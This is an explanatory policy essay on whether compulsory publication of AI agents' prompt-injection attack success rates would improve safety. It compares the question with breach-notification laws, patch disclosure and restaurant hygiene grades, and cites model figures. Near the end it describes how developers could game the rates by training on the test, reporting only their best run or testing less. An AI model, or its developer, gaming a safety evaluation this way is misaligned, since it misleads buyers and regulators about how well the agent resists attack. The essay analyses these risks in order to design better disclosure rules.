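The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to tell its data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company has to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high, so the 72-hour rule is mostly a form of confidential reporting. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to report only high-risk breaches (Slaughter and May, *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR?*).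 This was still a proposal as of August 20, 2026 (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, 2026).

A 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, also requires listed companies to announce a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. Five financial trade groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to scrap the rule. DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) lists their reasons, including that the rule interferes with police investigations and conflicts with confidential reporting to the government. The rule was still in force in June 2026, but the SEC was reviewing its disclosure requirements, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*.

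That dispute resembles the one over attack success rates. The banks say public filings help attackers, and one of their lobbyists, Anjelica Dortch, worries that AI systems could monitor the SEC's database and automatically scan every company that reports an attack. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports mandatory incident reporting, replies that a filing needn't identify the flaw or explain how the attackers got in. He argues that without public filings, investors couldn't judge how well a company manages its cyber risk.

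### Did breach laws reduce identity theft?

The best-known estimate comes from Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* They used identity theft reports from each state to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. States adopted disclosure laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in states with a new law to changes over the same period in states without one. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

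Schneier reported that an early version of the study, which used data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%. So the effect seems to be small, and the estimate changed a lot between versions.

The laws' true effect on identity theft could be larger than estimated. A letter about a breach may prompt someone to check their bank statements, discover a theft and report it, which raises the number of reported thefts even if the law is preventing some. A company that must notify its customers in one state may also decide to notify them in every state, which helps people in the comparison states and shrinks the measured difference. The true effect could also be smaller, because states that passed laws early may have been fighting identity theft in other ways at the same time.

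*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the question of whether breach notification laws work as "far from settled". In theory, they work mainly because companies want to protect their reputation and sales. But that depends on customers leaving companies that report breaches, and someone who has received similar letters from several companies may not bother to leave any of them.

Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* argues that the laws differ too much for a single answer. Some require companies to tell regulators or credit agencies as well as consumers. The laws also differ in who can enforce them and in how likely harm must be before a company has to report. Legislators drafting a law on attack success rates would face similar choices. They could put an agency in charge of checking the figures or leave buyers to interpret them on their own.

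### Disclosure and the speed of patches

The evidence that publicity makes software companies fix known flaws is stronger. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure made a company 137% more likely to release a patch on any given day. In their data, disclosing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

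The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched and found a pattern that doesn't fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. This may be because people report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those fastest anyway. Arora and colleagues found that companies patched severe flaws sooner, so a simple comparison of public and private reports could easily mislead.

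Investors may add to the pressure. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that a company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a flaw in its product became public.

Publishing an attack success rate would probably put less pressure on a developer than publishing a specific flaw does. Criminals can start using a flaw once it is public, so every day without a patch is dangerous. The company also knows exactly what to fix. A rate of 5% is less urgent, and engineers can't learn from it which part of the agent to change.

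### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

A restaurant hygiene grade is a closer parallel, because it summarises an inspection and can help people choose before anything goes wrong. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades on January 16, 1998. Restaurants that scored at least 90 out of 100 got an A, those in the 80s a B and those in the 70s a C. The grade went on a card for display at the entrance. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to require the cards, and most of the large ones did within a year.

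In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that restaurant inspection scores rose by about 5% after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards. They found that a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before the cards, but that an A raised revenue by about 5% afterwards. They also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

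In the raw data for 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne digestive disorders fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also used admissions for other digestive disorders as a comparison, in case people in Los Angeles had started going to hospital less.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) examined policy debates and found that supporters cited the fall in illness in 61% of them. The researchers had been planning a trial of grades around Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied too much for the trial to detect even a 20% fall reliably, and they wondered how the Los Angeles study had detected one.

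They collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella going back to 1964. The longer records showed a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked in the mid-1990s. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's five-year study covered the end of the outbreak, and salmonella accounted for 61% of the food-related admissions in their data. The table compares Los Angeles with neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants.

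| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles starts grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They put the other Southern California counties into Jin and Leslie's model as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated benefit there was about the same as in Los Angeles, though none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

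The model also wrongly assumed that outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-related illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend, when one was falling and the other rising. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the uncorrected model estimated that food-related admissions fell by about 24%. When Ho and colleagues let the two trends differ, the estimate became a 2% rise, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

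Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply in the same journal. They wrote that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, perhaps because restaurant chains raised their standards across the region.

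Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. The outbreak also explains much better than spillovers why salmonella fell by 41% in Orange County in 1998 but by only 20% in Los Angeles, which had the grades.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the Los Angeles case is still reasonable evidence that diners pay attention to grades and that restaurants respond. But it is no longer good evidence that grades prevent illness, and legislators shouldn't use the 20% figure to predict what a law on AI agents would achieve.

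### When grades work

A grade has to mean the same thing for every restaurant. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) found large inconsistencies in New York's grades and grade inflation in San Diego, where a card in the window did little to help diners tell restaurants apart. Public authorities ran both systems, so independent inspectors aren't enough to make grades reliable. Developers of AI agents mostly test their own products or pay the tester, which gives the tester a further reason to be generous.

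People may also stop paying attention to a grade that often changes by chance. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that school grades affected house prices at first, but that the effect faded because the grades were so erratic. An attack success rate based on a few scenarios could be just as erratic. With 14 scenarios, breaking one more raises the scenario-level rate by about seven percentage points.

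Buyers also need to see the information when they choose. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp, the review website, displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores compared with the others. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. The city had already been collecting the scores, so the improvement came from showing them on Yelp.

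Anthropic published its attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in a 212-page system card, as VentureBeat noted. Few people will read a document that long before they install a browser extension. An extension store could show the rate next to the install button and state which setting it applies to.

The effect of disclosure also depends on how easily buyers can switch. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can walk to the next restaurant, but a company that has connected an agent to its email, calendar and customer records might need months to replace it. Published attack success rates would therefore probably affect new purchases first.

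Even when the measure is good, voluntary display leaves gaps. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could opt out of grading, and only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, according to *Incomplete Disclosure*. Many of the restaurants that didn't post a grade were among the best. They seem to have expected customers to trust them without one, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants used their grades to stand out. A missing grade therefore isn't always a sign of poor quality, which counts against the theory that buyers can force everyone to disclose by assuming the worst.

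Ho recommends publishing detailed inspection data so that outsiders can check whether a grading system works. For AI agents, the equivalent data would include the number of successful attacks in each scenario. Ho and colleagues could check the Los Angeles study only because California had kept years of hospital and illness records.

### Have published rates changed anything?

The clearest reaction to published rates has come from journalists. VentureBeat wrote about the Opus 4.6 figures and later compared four developers' disclosures. The Decoder ran the hopeful headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, then explained in the article that the 0% rate applies only with auto mode on. Low rates can earn a developer favourable coverage, which gives it some incentive to reduce them.

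There is less evidence about buyers. Purchasing departments have started asking for attack success rates, but there is no public evidence that a developer has lost a large contract because its rate was high, and no insurer has publicly tied a premium to a rate. These decisions are usually private, so some may have gone unreported.

Rivals have reacted unevenly, since OpenAI began to publish more during 2026 but Google did not follow with Gemini 3.

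Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5, the largest improvement at a company that publishes its rates. Anthropic ran both models on the same test, so a change of test can't explain the fall. But the fall alone doesn't show that publishing the earlier rate led Anthropic to fix the problem.

The dates make that unlikely. Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 card on May 28, 2026, and the Opus 5 card in July. Developers usually spend months building a model, so Anthropic had probably done much of the work on Opus 5 before anyone outside the company saw the 31.5% figure.

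The results for Anthropic's other models are a stronger reason for doubt. On the same test, attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Claude Mythos 5 as against Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic made both models under the same publication policy, so something other than that policy must explain the difference.

Opus 4.8 was also an unusually weak starting point. The blog cozypet points out that Anthropic described it in its system card as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection. Publishing attack success rates had not prevented that decline. After an unusually bad result, the next one is likely to be better even if the developer doesn't change its practices.

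The size of the improvement also depends on the test. The Decoder reported that on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. This is less than a threefold reduction, compared with more than eightfold in the browser test.

Some gains came from safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in a browser was 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with its new ones. Anthropic had built the new safeguards before it published that comparison. Earlier publicity or the prospect of publishing might have encouraged the work, but so might the wish to sell a browser agent that people can trust.

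Attack success rates have also fallen at companies that publish less. In PromptArmor's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Google model did best. Developers can therefore make large improvements without detailed public reports, though publication may still help, since Google might have done even better under more public pressure.

To isolate the effect of publication, researchers would have to use the same outside test to compare companies that start publishing their attack success rates with companies that don't. Suppose both groups start at 10%, and the rate falls to 4% among the publishers and 5% among the others. Publication might then account for only one point of the publishers' six-point fall, since the other companies improved by five points without it. Even that one point could have another cause, because companies that expect to improve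 are more likely to start publishing.

A compulsory rule would remove developers' choice about whether to report, but its effect on safety would still be hard to study. Researchers could compare states with and without data breach notification laws because each state's law covered that state's residents. But a developer normally sells the same agent across the country, so a New York law would also change the agent that people in Texas use. If the rule applied only above a revenue threshold, researchers could compare developers just above and just below it, though there may be too few of them for a reliable answer.

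### How companies adapt to disclosure rules

A company can improve its published score in ways that don't help the public. Ho and colleagues cite a study that concluded that report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because hospitals became more selective about patients. A hospital that avoids very sick people will have a lower death rate even if its surgeons are no better. An AI developer could similarly leave a risky feature out of the tested version, or label it experimental and sell it anyway.

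Developers could also train their models to pass the official test. Keeping the scenarios secret and replacing some of them regularly would make this harder, but outsiders can't easily check a developer's promise to keep test material out of training.

Developers can also report a lower rate by repeating the test and publishing only the best result. In New York, a restaurant that misses an A on its first inspection gets another before it is graded, which gives it time to clean up but also a second chance at a lucky score. Suppose 5% of attacks on an agent succeed and the official test has 100 independent attempts. One run has about a 12% chance of producing a rate of 2% or lower. A developer that runs the test five times has a 47% chance of getting at least one such result. A law should therefore require developers to report every official run or have an outsider run the test once.

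Lawyers would also influence the reports. The SEC's four-day reporting deadline starts only when a company decides that an attack is material. In the two years after the SEC clarified the rule in 2024, 29 companies reported a material attack and 50 used a separate section for voluntary reports, according to Debevoise & Plimpton figures cited by American Banker. The figures show how much depends on the company's own judgment. They aren't evidence that any company broke the rule, because SEC staff had told companies to use the voluntary section for incidents they had not judged material.

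A developer's lawyers could apply the same caution to an attack success rate. If the law asked only for "the rate", they might report the attempt-level rate measured with every safeguard on, and leave out the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. The report would be accurate but nearly useless for comparing products. A detailed list of required figures would leave less room for this, though it would need updating as agents change.

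Disclosure duties can also give attackers leverage. Erez Liebermann, a former SEC enforcement official who now represents companies at Debevoise, says that attackers have mentioned the SEC's disclosure rule while negotiating ransoms. One gang reported its victim to the SEC to increase the pressure. Publishing attack success rates on a fixed schedule would mostly avoid this problem, because no attacker could trigger a report.

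The most damaging way developers could respond to compulsory disclosure would be to test less. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, so a company that monitors its systems badly will have less to report. A law that made developers publish every test they ran would similarly penalise the ones that looked hardest for weaknesses. To avoid that, legislators could require one demanding test of each finished agent and let developers keep their other experiments private. Engineers could then keep trying to break their own products without raising the published rate.
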